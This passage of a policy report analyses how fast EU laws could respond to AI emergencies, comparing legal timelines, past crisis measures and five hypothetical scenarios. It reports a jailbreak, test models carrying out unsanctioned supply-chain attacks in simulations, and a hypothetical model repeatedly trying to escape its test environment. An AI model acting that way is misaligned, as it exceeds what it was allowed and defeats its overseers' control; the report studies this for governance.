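The fastest case assumes that the evidence is convincing on day 0, nobody objects, and officials work through the weekend and meet by video. If the Council has to vote, the Commission sends its proposal on day 2, and the Council adopts and publishes the act on day 4. The plausible case allows time to gather evidence and gives the Council 14 days, about what it needed for several past emergency measures.

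### IMERA, from an alert to an answer

Suppose several governments ban exports of water pumps after severe floods, and the Commission wants to know how many pumps European factories can make. Under the European Union's text of IMERA, a plausible timeline would be:

- **Day 0:** A national liaison office alerts the Commission.
- **Day 7:** The IMERA Board, which represents the member states, gives its opinion. No deadline applies.
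- **Day 14:** The Commission proposes emergency mode and a list of crisis-relevant goods. No deadline applies.
- **Day 28:** The Council activates the mode and adopts the list. No deadline applies.
- **Day 31:** After consulting the Board again, the Commission invites pump manufacturers to answer voluntarily. No deadline applies.
- **Day 38:** The voluntary round ends. The Commission chooses how long it lasts.
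- **Day 42:** The Commission adopts an implementing act through the urgent procedure and sends each company a decision. The companies now have to answer or explain why they can't.
- **Day 70:** The last answers arrive. Companies have had 20 working days, the longest period the law allows.

Only the last step has a limit in days, and the Commission can choose a shorter limit. A company has until two days before its deadline to request an extension, and IMERA sets no maximum length for the extension.

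In the fastest case, the Council acts on day 4, the voluntary round takes two days, and the Commission sends its decisions on day 7. If the Commission allowed three days for answers, it would have them on day 10. Judges might not consider three days a "reasonable time limit" for a large manufacturer with dozens of suppliers.

Without the urgent procedure, the Commission would normally have to give the committee of national representatives 14 days' notice of a meeting. In the plausible case, companies would then receive their decisions on day 56 and answer by day 84.

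The Commission might also be able to skip the voluntary round, which would save about ten days. Article 27 allows a compulsory request if information from earlier sources, including monitoring in vigilance mode, is still insufficient. If that monitoring had produced only a few vague answers about pumps, the Commission could argue that it did not need to ask again, although a company might dispute this reading.

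Some effects come sooner. Governments have to lift their bans on exporting pumps to other member states as soon as the Council has acted, which would be on day 28, or day 4 in the fastest case. The Commission could open the faster product approval procedures a day or so later.

### Why a priority-rated request takes longer

Priority-rated requests under Article 29 have no urgent procedure, unlike information requests and product approval under Articles 27 and 28. The Commission can ask a pump manufacturer to put an order first, and the manufacturer can agree the same day, but the committee must give its opinion before the order becomes binding.

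In the fastest case, the Commission consults the company's home country and sends the request on day 5, the company accepts on day 6, and a three-day written vote under EU committee rules ends on day 9. A single committee member could disrupt this timetable by asking for a meeting.

The plausible case is much slower because the Commission must first show that IMERA's other measures would not solve the shortage. If it waits for the answers on day 70, takes a week to consult the home country, gives the company another week to decide and then gives the committee 14 days' notice, the order becomes binding on day 98. The Commission also can't demand information specifically to prepare a priority-rated request, because Article 27 does not list that as a permitted purpose, so it would have to rely on what the answers showed about the alternatives.

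A willing manufacturer could start making pumps while the committee deliberated. But it would not yet be protected against claims from its other customers, so its lawyers might advise it to wait.

### The Chips Act

Under the EU's *Chips Act* (2023), the Council could activate the crisis stage as early as day 4, and the Commission could send questions that recipients must answer on day 5. The Commission doesn't have to invite voluntary answers first, as it does under IMERA.

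The evidence would probably take longer to collect than under IMERA, because governments usually announce export bans and border closures, whereas information about a hospital supplier's remaining chips is private. In the Nexperia case, the Commission had not begun the activation procedure after 27 days. The plausible case therefore assumes 28 days before the proposal and 14 for the Council. The Commission must then develop its questions with the Board, which takes another week, so companies receive them on day 49. They have two weeks to reply and answer by day 63.

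The Commission would then need perhaps two weeks to consult the Board and hear the company, and could give a priority-rated order on day 77. In the fastest case, it could do so on day 7. Both figures assume that the Commission has adopted the practical rules for such orders. A new batch of chips takes four to six months to make, so after an order on day 77, a hospital supplier would receive its chips between about day 197 and day 257.

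### Platforms and AI

The Digital Services Act could be the quickest of the EU-level crisis laws. The national regulators could recommend a crisis decision on day 0 and the Commission adopt it on day 1. More plausibly, the regulators would take three days to check the threat and vote, and the Commission would take four to show that action is strictly necessary. Platforms would then have to respond from day 7, and might have their chosen measures working by day 14.

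A national authority that already had proof that an AI system was dangerous could skip the hearing and issue an order on day 2. Usually it would have to investigate first, which would take 60 days in the plausible case, with 30 days to get information from another member state and 30 for testing. After a hearing of ten working days, it would issue the order on day 74. The company would then have up to 15 working days, until day 95, to correct the fault.

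If the company refused and the authority banned the system that day, the other countries would have three months to object. The ban would apply across the EU from around day 186 if none objected, or up to three months later if the Commission had to settle a dispute. The calculation assumes that the high-risk rules, due in December 2027, already apply.

Against a general-purpose model, the Commission could also act on day 2, since the European Commission's text of Article 93 requires neither a dialogue nor an evaluation before a withdrawal request. A cautious Commission would probably take longer, for example:

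- a week to study the first reports
- two weeks to get answers from the provider
- a week to consult the AI Board
- 30 days to evaluate the model
- ten working days for the hearing

The Commission would request the withdrawal on day 72 and might give the provider two weeks to comply. If the provider refused, the Commission would need at least another 21 days before it could impose a fine.

Even this estimate could be optimistic. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had apparently only asked questions about the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It may have decided that the incidents did not justify further action, so the delay is weak evidence of how it would handle an ongoing disaster.

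The Council could also write a new measure under Article 122, the treaty's emergency article. Drafting it would take longer than activating an existing law, so the fastest case is day 5. The plausible case is day 28, with one week for evidence, one for drafting and two for the Council. Parliament would probably not slow this down. Under a December 2020 agreement that Mańko describes, it may examine proposals with large effects on the EU budget, but an order to stop a model would cost the budget almost nothing.

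### The estimates compared

| Power | Time limits in the law | Fastest: duty begins | Plausible: duty begins | Plausible: company complies | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Act information request | None | Day 5 | Day 49 | Day 63 | Detecting |
| Chips Act priority-rated order (practical rules missing in June 2026) | None before the order | Day 7 | Day 77 | Days 197–257 | Carrying out |
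| IMERA information request | At most 20 working days to answer | Day 7 | Day 42 | Day 70 | Deciding |
| IMERA priority-rated request, if the company accepts | Normally 14 days' notice for the committee | Day 9 | Day 98 | Depends on the product | Deciding |
| Digital Services Act crisis decision | None before the decision | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 14 | Carrying out |
| National order against an AI system | Normally at least 10 working days for the hearing; at most 15 to correct the fault | Day 2 | Day 74 | Day 95 | Detecting |
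| Commission request to withdraw an AI model | Normally at least 10 working days for the hearing | Day 2 | Day 72 | Day 86 | Detecting |
| New measure under Article 122 | None | Day 5 | Day 28 | Depends on the measure | Deciding |

The cyber crisis plan and the Cyber Solidarity Act are missing from the table because they don't let the EU give orders to companies.

In the fastest case, each power takes less than ten days to use. Plausible cases range from one to 14 weeks, so evidence and willingness to act matter far more than the formal deadlines.

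### How fast the EU has acted before

The quickest comparable measure came early in the pandemic. On Saturday 14 March 2020, the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/402*, which required companies to get a permit before sending masks, gloves and other protective equipment outside the EU. The regulation took effect the next day because the Commission wanted to stop traders from emptying European stocks before the rules applied. National authorities had up to five working days to decide on a permit application, or ten in exceptional cases.

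The Commission could move so fast because a 2015 law on exports already let it act immediately in an emergency. In that sense, it used a standby power. But it acted a month after EU health ministers discussed the outbreak on 13 February, and after a joint purchase of protective equipment had begun. It also had to correct its hasty rules. Global Trade Alert's *EU*, an entry in a database of trade measures, records that the Commission exempted Norway, Switzerland and the other members of the European Free Trade Association on 19 March. A successor regulation expired on 25 May 2020, according to *Personal protective equipment (PPE) export control process* (2020), a British government guide.

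The closest precedent for activating IMERA is the Emergency Support Instrument, a 2016 framework that lets the EU pay for help inside its own territory. The European Commission proposed activating it for COVID-19 on 2 April 2020 (*Proposal for a Council Regulation activating the emergency support*, 2020), and the Council of the European Union agreed 12 days later. The existing law was not quite suitable, so *Council Regulation (EU) 2020/521* (2020) also extended it to cover ventilators, medicines and tests, and let the Commission buy goods for governments.

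The Council backdated the support to 1 February so that it could cover costs from earlier in the outbreak. Orders can't be backdated in the same way, because nobody can obey an order before receiving it. The regulation also sped up purchasing. Officials were to award each contract within 24 hours of evaluating the bids.

During the 2022 energy crisis, the Council adopted several measures under Article 122, including the two that Cleary Gottlieb names. The first, on saving gas, took 16 days, from the Commission's proposal on 20 July to the Council's adoption on 5 August. In it, the Council asked governments to cut gas use by 15% and placed few direct duties on companies. The second, on electricity prices, took 22 days, from 14 September to 6 October, but its cap on the revenues of many power producers began only on 1 December, 78 days after the proposal.

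On 3 December 2025, the Commission proposed a ban on returning the Russian central bank's frozen assets. EU ambassadors agreed on a revised text by a "very clear majority" and started a written vote, according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025). The Council adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) on 12 December, nine days after the proposal, and it took effect on 14 December. Banks and other institutions had little to change because EU sanctions had already frozen the assets.

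These four Council measures took 9, 12, 16 and 22 days, a median of 14. SAFE, the EU's defence loan scheme, took 69 days, from the Commission's proposal on 19 March 2025 to the Council's adoption on 27 May. SIEPS, a Swedish institute for European policy studies, notes that SAFE and the Russian assets measure were the only regulations under Article 122 that year.

The Council has acted faster under its sanctions powers. The Commission's president announced a ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik on 27 February 2022, the Council adopted it on 1 March, and broadcasters and online platforms had to comply from 2 March. The ban required unanimity, which is normally harder to reach than a qualified majority. In an extreme case, the Council could therefore realistically decide within two days of a proposal.

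### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The fastest known restrictions on AI services in Europe came from a national authority under data protection law. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The regulator objected that OpenAI did not properly inform people, had no clear legal basis for collecting training data and did not check users' ages.

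OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March. On 11 April, the authority listed the changes it wanted. The service returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order, once OpenAI had added privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The authority did not issue the €15 million fine until December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

The authority was even quicker with DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot that became popular in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the companies behind the service how they used personal data and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, two days after asking, the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

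The results were less clear this time. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before the order, so the order can't have caused its removal. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about false answers, which suggests that people in Italy could still use the service. OpenAI had an incentive to cooperate because it wanted to keep its Italian customers, but a company that denies being subject to European law has much less reason to do so.

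The Italian authority could rely on missing privacy information and unsatisfactory answers, without having to show that either chatbot was dangerous. Those grounds are much easier to establish than, say, a model's ability to help someone attack a power grid. The cases show that a national regulator can issue an order against an AI company within two days, but not that it could investigate a complex technical danger in that time.

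### What these cases can show

The examples are few, most had strong political support, and all ended in adoption. Proposals that governments quietly drop, or that the Commission never makes because it expects to lose, have no adoption date and so are not counted. The real average for difficult cases is therefore probably longer than 14 days.

Counting the days from proposal to vote also leaves out the time before the proposal. *EU Emergency*, a study of Article 122, observes that in the crises since 2008, member states sometimes tried to "go it alone" before they found a common solution. If the mask controls had a proposal date, it would be close to 14 March, at least a month after the warnings began.

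The time between adoption and effect also varies. The mask controls stopped shipments within a day, while the electricity revenue cap began eight weeks after its adoption. The emergency support paid for equipment that suppliers still had to make and deliver.

The cases also do not cover an order to withdraw an AI model, which would probably meet more resistance than keeping masks in Europe or spending money on hospitals.

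### Detecting, deciding and carrying out

The total number of days combines three delays. Detection lasts until officials have enough evidence to begin a formal decision. The decision stage covers opinions, hearings and votes. Implementation is the time a company needs to comply.

In the plausible case, an IMERA information request would take seven days for detecting the emergency, 35 for deciding to act and 28 for carrying out the request. Most of the 35 days are spent on the two stages of activation, first by the Council and then by the Commission. Preparing a proposal and agreeing on a questionnaire in advance could save weeks, while better monitoring would save a few days at most. A ready draft would also save time under Article 122.

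Detection is the longest stage of a Chips Act information request, taking 28 of the 63 days. The Commission's proposed right to question companies before the crisis stage would shorten it. This would do little to speed up a priority-rated order, because the plant would still need months to make the chips.

Under the Digital Services Act, carrying out could take the longest, because the first measures a platform chooses may not work.

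For AI systems and models, detecting the problem takes most of the time, at 60 of 95 days for a national order and 58 of 86 for a Commission request. Carrying out the order or request is usually quick, since a provider can switch off an online service within hours, as OpenAI did in Italy. This is much harder if people have already downloaded the model, because no provider can reliably delete copies from other people's computers.

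Day 0 may also come late. If the first warning is a company's own incident report, the time allowed for reporting, up to 15 days, comes before day 0. If the company doesn't notice the problem, or decides it isn't serious enough to report, the delay has no limit.

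## Five AI emergencies tested against the existing powers

No EU law defines an AI emergency. The AI Act defines systemic risks and serious incidents, while IMERA and the Digital Services Act (DSA) each have their own definition of a crisis. Officials facing a dangerous AI model would have to work out which of these definitions the facts met.

### What counts as an AI emergency

Most published definitions concern misuse or loss of control. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what to do after control is lost, and separates the immediate response (containing the system and neutralising the threat)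 from longer-term resilience. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) also covers catastrophic misuse, and its threshold is deaths, injuries or property losses on the scale of a major natural disaster. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) stress that the threats are time-sensitive.

A reasonable definition combining these elements is a situation in which an AI model or system is causing or about to cause severe harm to many people or to essential services, and ordinary procedures would be too slow to prevent much of it. A sudden loss of AI chips or services does not fit, because the harm comes from a lack of AI rather than from dangerous AI. But the EU's supply laws look best suited to that kind of emergency.

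Deciding when a serious problem becomes an emergency is harder. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that researchers from RAND Europe and two partner institutes ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for cyber attacks. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit, likewise found that definitions of AI incidents are inconsistent and that the capacity to respond exists only on paper.

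The table shows which EU powers over companies would be available in five invented emergencies.

| Emergency | Chips Act | IMERA | DSA crisis decision | Powers over AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular model helps attackers | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Attacks disable hospitals and payments | Only if chips run short | Only if trade or supply chains suffer | Only for harmful online content | If investigators identify the model |
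| Anyone can copy a dangerous model | No | No | Possibly, against platforms that spread it | Against the provider, but not the copies |
| Europe loses AI chips or services | For chips, if critical sectors suffer | Possibly, for services | No | No |
| A foreign company has a dangerous unreleased model | No | No | No | Mostly no |

### A popular model that helps attackers

Suppose researchers in Leuven find that a popular American AI model will help almost anyone break into hospital networks. Its provider sells access in all 27 member states, and break-ins have begun.

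The Commission's powers over general-purpose models fit this case well. The harm to public health and security is foreseeable and could spread through every product built on the model, so the model would very probably count as a systemic risk. The Commission would not need the Council's approval to demand the provider's test results or to request that the provider restrict or withdraw the model.

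The European Commission could also order interim measures on preliminary evidence of an infringement, but only before opening proceedings for a fine. If it opened those proceedings on the first day to show determination, it would apparently lose this option. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) called this limit arbitrary and asked the Commission to drop it and to confirm in the rules that interim measures cover models already in use. The final text includes neither change, though its wording about "preventing" a model from being made available is probably broad enough to stop a provider from continuing to supply one.

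The US government dealt with a similar problem in June 2026. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, that worked on Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June they ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of everyone who used its shared cloud systems, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The company objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had unlocked one cybersecurity capability in a single instance, and a provider would make the same objection to an EU order.

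The Commission might also have to rely on the provider's account of how dangerous the model was. In the RAND exercises, officials had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and relied on what its developer told them. They were also reluctant to act against the developer because their government had funded it, and acting would have meant admitting a failure. A government that had invested in a European developer such as Mistral could be reluctant for the same reason.

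Withdrawing the model would leave others with similar abilities on the market. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, comparable to Fable, stayed available throughout the American restrictions. Attackers could switch to another model, while hospitals that had used the withdrawn one to find weaknesses in their own systems would lose it. The Commission could ask the provider to keep serving vetted defenders, but someone would need to have chosen them beforehand.

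### Attacks on hospitals and payments

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, suggest that AI could carry out much of a serious cyber attack by itself. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Specialists had reviewed the network's security, and nobody had planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

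The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The tests therefore don't show that a criminal with an ordinary account could do the same to a well-guarded bank. But criminals may get around safeguards or use a model that has none, and many hospitals are probably easier targets than Zero Energy.

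Suppose attackers using AI shut down the computers of 80 hospitals in Poland, Austria and Italy within a week, and stop card payments in Austria. The EU's cyber crisis network could begin coordinating at once, and the three governments could request teams from the Cybersecurity Reserve. Under NIS2, national authorities could order hospitals to protect their systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act sets cybersecurity rules for banks.

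Emergency mode under IMERA would be less certain. Cancelled hospital operations do not restrict free movement or break a supply chain, and IMERA excludes payment services. The case would be stronger if Austrian shops could not pay their suppliers, food deliveries stopped and neighbouring countries began holding back goods. The Commission could then ask companies about their stocks of replacement computers and buy some for the affected governments, which would help with the damage but not stop the attack.

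If investigators traced the attacks to a particular model on the EU market, the Commission could request that its provider restrict or withdraw it. Tracing the attacks might take weeks, since attackers can combine several models or run one on their own computers. Finding and arresting the attackers would remain a job for the police and intelligence services.

Hospitals would also have to repair the weaknesses that let the attackers in. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adopted in July, warns that AI's ability to find such weaknesses is improving faster than its ability to fix them. The plan encourages governments to use spare hours from the Cybersecurity Reserve to scan for weaknesses. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to manage weaknesses in their products, but it will not apply fully until 11 December 2027.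 In the RAND exercises, national agencies did not know how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they could not decide whom to help first.

### A dangerous model that anyone can copy

Halfway through the same exercises, the organisers introduced a second model that was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download the files needed to run it. Shamir and colleagues report that this removed the government's leverage over the first developer.

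The result would be similar under EU law. If a provider had published the files itself, the Commission could ask it to withdraw them, and the provider could delete them from its website. But if thieves had stolen and published the files, the provider would have nothing to withdraw. A provider that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the theft within five days, but by then people on several continents might have copies.

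Authorities could still act against companies that used a copy openly. A start-up that offered a chatbot based on the stolen model would be the provider of an AI system, even if it had not altered the model, and a national authority could order that system off the market if it was dangerous. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the Commission's draft guidelines apply the rules for AI systems to a company that merely builds an existing model into its product.

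National authorities might also use their power over websites that offer dangerous products, although a site's operator could dispute whether a file of model weights is a product. A large search engine subject to a DSA crisis decision might choose to stop linking to the files. These measures would make the model harder to find, which could deter casual users, but they would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded it from using it.

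The EU would have its best chance to act before the files spread. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to protect them against theft, and the Commission could request restrictions if it learned of poor security in time. The Commission expects this case to become more likely. In its Action Plan, it says the gap between open and closed models is narrowing and expects criminals to gain the most advanced abilities over time. Once they do, hospitals and power companies would have to rely on their own defences.

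### Losing AI chips or a foreign AI service

If the supply of advanced AI chips stopped, the Council could activate the crisis stage once critical sectors had suffered serious harm, but European plants could not make the missing chips. The American order of June 2026 gave Europe some experience of a different problem, the loss of an AI service.

The order was a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the two models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). European organisations that had used the models for cyber defence lost access without notice. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of getting one. The EU negotiated with the White House, and a Commission spokesperson said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US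 export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on current and future models. The government can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

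No EU supply law would have helped much. Activating IMERA would plausibly have taken 28 days, and the models were back by then. The disruption was also too mild. Shamir considered the short-term harm limited because other models could do most of the work and European public services did not yet depend heavily on American AI.

That could change. Suppose that by 2030, emergency call centres, tax offices and hospital laboratories in ten countries all depend on one American AI service, and another order cuts them off overnight. If governments then kept scarce computing capacity for their own citizens, the Council would have a reasonable case for emergency mode. The Commission could ask European cloud companies about their capacity and buy access to another model on behalf of several governments. It could not order the American company to restore the service, and the company could not lawfully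 do so anyway.

Under a 2023 law against economic coercion, the EU can also impose trade restrictions on another country that uses trade to force a political decision on the EU. The law would not cover a genuine security measure. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues against reading the June order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, even if it was misguided or disproportionate.

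For now, the Commission plans to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on access to AI models with advanced cyber abilities, including what to do if a provider or foreign government withdraws that access. The guidance will create no new obligations for providers. The Commission is also considering joint purchases of access, but a contract would offer little protection against an American export ban. Shamir would rather Europe build leverage over the United States. Leading developers need data centres, which Europe could host, and the chip industry depends on Dutch suppliers. This might make the American government hesitate to cut Europe off, although data centres take years to build and American companies must obey American orders wherever their computers are.

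The Commission also wants Europe to have its own advanced models, but estimates that this would require hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors.

### An unreleased model outside the EU

Suppose a developer in California is testing a new model that repeatedly tries to escape from its test environment. Nobody in Europe can use the model, and a worried employee sends the AI Office the internal test results.

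The AI Act's rules on models exclude research before release. The Commission might already know that the model exists, because the developer's duty to notify the Commission can arise during training. It could question the developer, especially if the developer sells other models in Europe. But the developer could reply that the Act does not cover an experiment in California.

Whether the Act applies depends partly on how the company uses the model. The draft guidelines that Mason Hayes & Curran describe treat a model as on the market if the provider offers products or services that include it. The Commission would have a good argument that the Act applied if the Californian company used the new model to answer questions from European customers, but a weak one if only the company's researchers used it.

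Interim measures could at most keep the model out of Europe, which would help little if it could do harm without being released. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models among several real incidents during cybersecurity tests. In the institute's own simulations, run before the model's public release and with some safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

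The EU has less capacity for such testing. Most leading outside evaluators are based elsewhere, and the Commission plans to support a European evaluation capacity only from 2027. Even with reliable test results, the Commission could not order the Californian company to pause training, disconnect the model or delete it.

The American government might be able to do so, and its letter to Anthropic shows how quickly it can act. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to notify a government agency of incidents within 24 hours, and the agency could then coordinate emergency containment. Europe would benefit if the United States adopted such a system and shared the reports, but could not force it to do either. The Council could in theory impose sanctions on the company, but this would require unanimity, and it is hard to imagine all 27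 governments agreeing over a failed experiment. If the model escaped and damaged European networks, the EU could help the victims, as it would after any other cyber attack.

### Whether a predicted crisis can be "unexpected"

IMERA applies only to events that are "exceptional, unexpected and sudden". Researchers have warned about AI-driven cyber attacks for years, so a company or government that opposed activation could argue that such an attack was not unexpected.

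The argument is probably weak. Recital 7 lists forest fires, earthquakes and large-scale cyber attacks as examples of crises that IMERA might cover, and calls such events "reasonably unexpected". Italy will have more earthquakes, but nobody knows when the next one will come or which towns it will damage. An AI-driven attack that closed 80 hospitals in a week would be unexpected in the same way.

The objection would be stronger if officials had received a specific warning. If a provider told the AI Office in March that criminals were preparing to use its model to attack hospitals, and the attacks came in September, a court might ask what the Commission had done in the meantime. A slow deterioration, such as AI-assisted fraud that grew by a few per cent every month, would be even harder to fit into the definition.

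The AI Act avoids this problem because its definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm. A warning would therefore strengthen the case for acting against the model, even if it made emergency mode under IMERA harder to justify.

### AI and cloud services on the IMERA list

Since IMERA does not exclude digital services, the Council could reasonably list cloud storage as essential if hospitals had to move their records to undamaged data centres. AI tools for repairing damaged software might qualify too.

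Listing a service would make only some of IMERA's measures available. The Commission could ask cloud companies about their capacity if there was a severe shortage, and governments could not stop those companies from serving customers in other member states. But priority-rated requests cover only goods, so the Commission could not use one to ask a cloud company to put hospitals ahead of an online game. The company could choose to do so anyway, but it would not have IMERA's protection against claims from the game's owner.

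The Commission could try to get around this by requesting equipment. A complete server is a product, but IMERA excludes the chips inside it, and the manufacturer might not have enough of them. The Commission could also argue that software is a good. A 2021 case about commercial agents gives this some support, because the Court of Justice treated software supplied with a permanent licence as goods. But most customers rent access to AI that runs on the provider's computers, which looks much more like a service.

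### Using a supply law to stop something

Increasing supply doesn't help when people should stop using an AI model, and neither IMERA nor the Chips Act lets the Commission order a model's withdrawal. IMERA could even hinder national bans. Suppose five governments respond to a dangerous AI system by blocking different services, and one also blocks a harmless tool that hospitals elsewhere use to restore their records. These bans would restrict the free movement of services and could help justify emergency mode. If the Council then listed the hospital tool, the government that had blocked it might have to lift its ban, which would be sensible. But a government with good reason to suspect the tool would have to defend its ban during the emergency, under rules that lawmakers wrote to keep trade moving.

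The conflict is limited, because governments may still impose justified and proportionate restrictions that IMERA does not prohibit. The Council also decides what goes on the list and is unlikely to include a service it believes is dangerous. It would be better to act under the AI Act before the 27 governments each adopt a different solution.

### Article 122 as a stopgap

Article 122, the treaty's emergency article, would fit some of these cases much better than others. A sudden loss of AI services or chips comes close to its wording on severe difficulties in the supply of certain products. The Council could use it to ration computing capacity or make cloud companies serve hospitals first, neither of which IMERA allows. Support for companies that had lost their payment systems would also be easy to describe as economic.

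An order to stop a dangerous model would probably qualify under Article 122 only if the article's economic requirement were read broadly. A provider would also argue that the EU already has a law for withdrawing AI models and that the Council was avoiding that law's conditions. The Council could reply that Article 122 does not depend on other legislation, but ministers might reasonably hesitate to test this in court during an emergency.

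The Council could also use Article 122 to fill a specific gap, for example by requiring European cloud companies to stop running a stolen model, which no other EU power clearly allows at present. Such an order would not affect copies on private computers, and the article gives the Council no more authority over a laboratory in California than the AI Act gives the Commission.

### The case for a dedicated power

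Supporters of emergency powers for AI argue that governments should not have to invent them during a disaster. In its AI security work, The Future Society points out that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, "but reporting is not response". *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, calls for "off-the-shelf" tools that governments and international organisations can use as soon as a crisis begins. The paper suggests that rapid progress on global AI governance may be politically possible only in a crisis, which makes it more important to have good drafts ready.

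The most direct proposal for powers over AI companies comes from Britain. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, recommended that a British AI law include emergency powers for the government. Ministers could demand information from AI developers, tell them what to do and, as a last step, limit who can use their models. The proposal draws on the experience of COVID-19, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

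Proposals at EU level are usually broader. *Law of duty*, a policy brief from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues for an EU Preparedness Act inspired by the US Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct domestic industry in an emergency. Such a law could help with shortages, but a power to stop a dangerous product would need different rules. Arribas goes further in a 2024 paper for the Jacques Delors Institute, outlining an EU state of emergency with conditions for declaring it, an allocation of powers, checks and balances, and rules for any limits on fundamental rights.

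A dedicated AI power could solve several of the problems in the five cases. Lawmakers could let the Commission order a model's suspension even if the provider had broken no rule, and set daily penalties for refusal. They could extend the orders to cloud companies and websites that spread copies. They could agree on thresholds in advance, which the officials in the RAND exercises wanted. The Commission could then spend the first day of an emergency checking whether the facts met the thresholds instead of debating what they should be.

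### The case against it

The Commission says the EU already has enough law. Virkkunen told reporters in July 2026 that the new action plan would not come with new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. In the plan, the Commission calls the existing laws "a solid framework" that can cope with new technology and threats if authorities implement them effectively. The Commission proposed most of these laws, so it is not a neutral judge of them. But the powers over AI models do cover the most obvious emergency, and the Commission has barely begun to use them.

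A new law would also not relieve the AI Office's shortage of experts. If the same small team had to decide whether to trigger an emergency power, it would need just as long to understand the model. Hiring more evaluators might save more days than any change to the law.

A more serious objection is that governments could misuse emergency powers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that a narrow group of people increasingly decides, on national security grounds, who may use advanced AI and on what terms. The June order illustrates the concern. Shamir finds it plausible that the US government wanted to keep Fable from everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were available. Anthropic had recently clashed with the Pentagon, which made the government's motives harder to judge. A European government that disliked a chatbot's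 political answers might also be tempted to declare an emergency.

RUSI's paper also warns that attention to the most advanced models may distract from basic cybersecurity, such as secure logins and protection against phishing. These precautions would help against attacks using any model, including a stolen one.

Both sides can appeal to legal certainty. Companies could not easily plan for a power that depended on a vague term such as "AI emergency", and a broad definition would invite misuse. But companies can't plan for an improvised Article 122 measure either, and the legal basis for the Commission's interim measures is already open to challenge. A precise threshold could reduce the uncertainty but might miss the next emergency.

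An amendment to the AI Act would probably be better than a separate emergency law, because it would give the power to officials who already supervise the models, and the Commission could stop a model without first establishing that a general crisis existed. The amendment could put interim measures into the Act itself, let the Commission use them against a dangerous model whose provider had followed the rules, and keep them available after proceedings begin, as Uuk wants. Uuk also asks for clear rules on periodic penalties, which would make ignoring an order more expensive. To limit misuse, lawmakers could require published reasons, a short expiry date and rapid court review.
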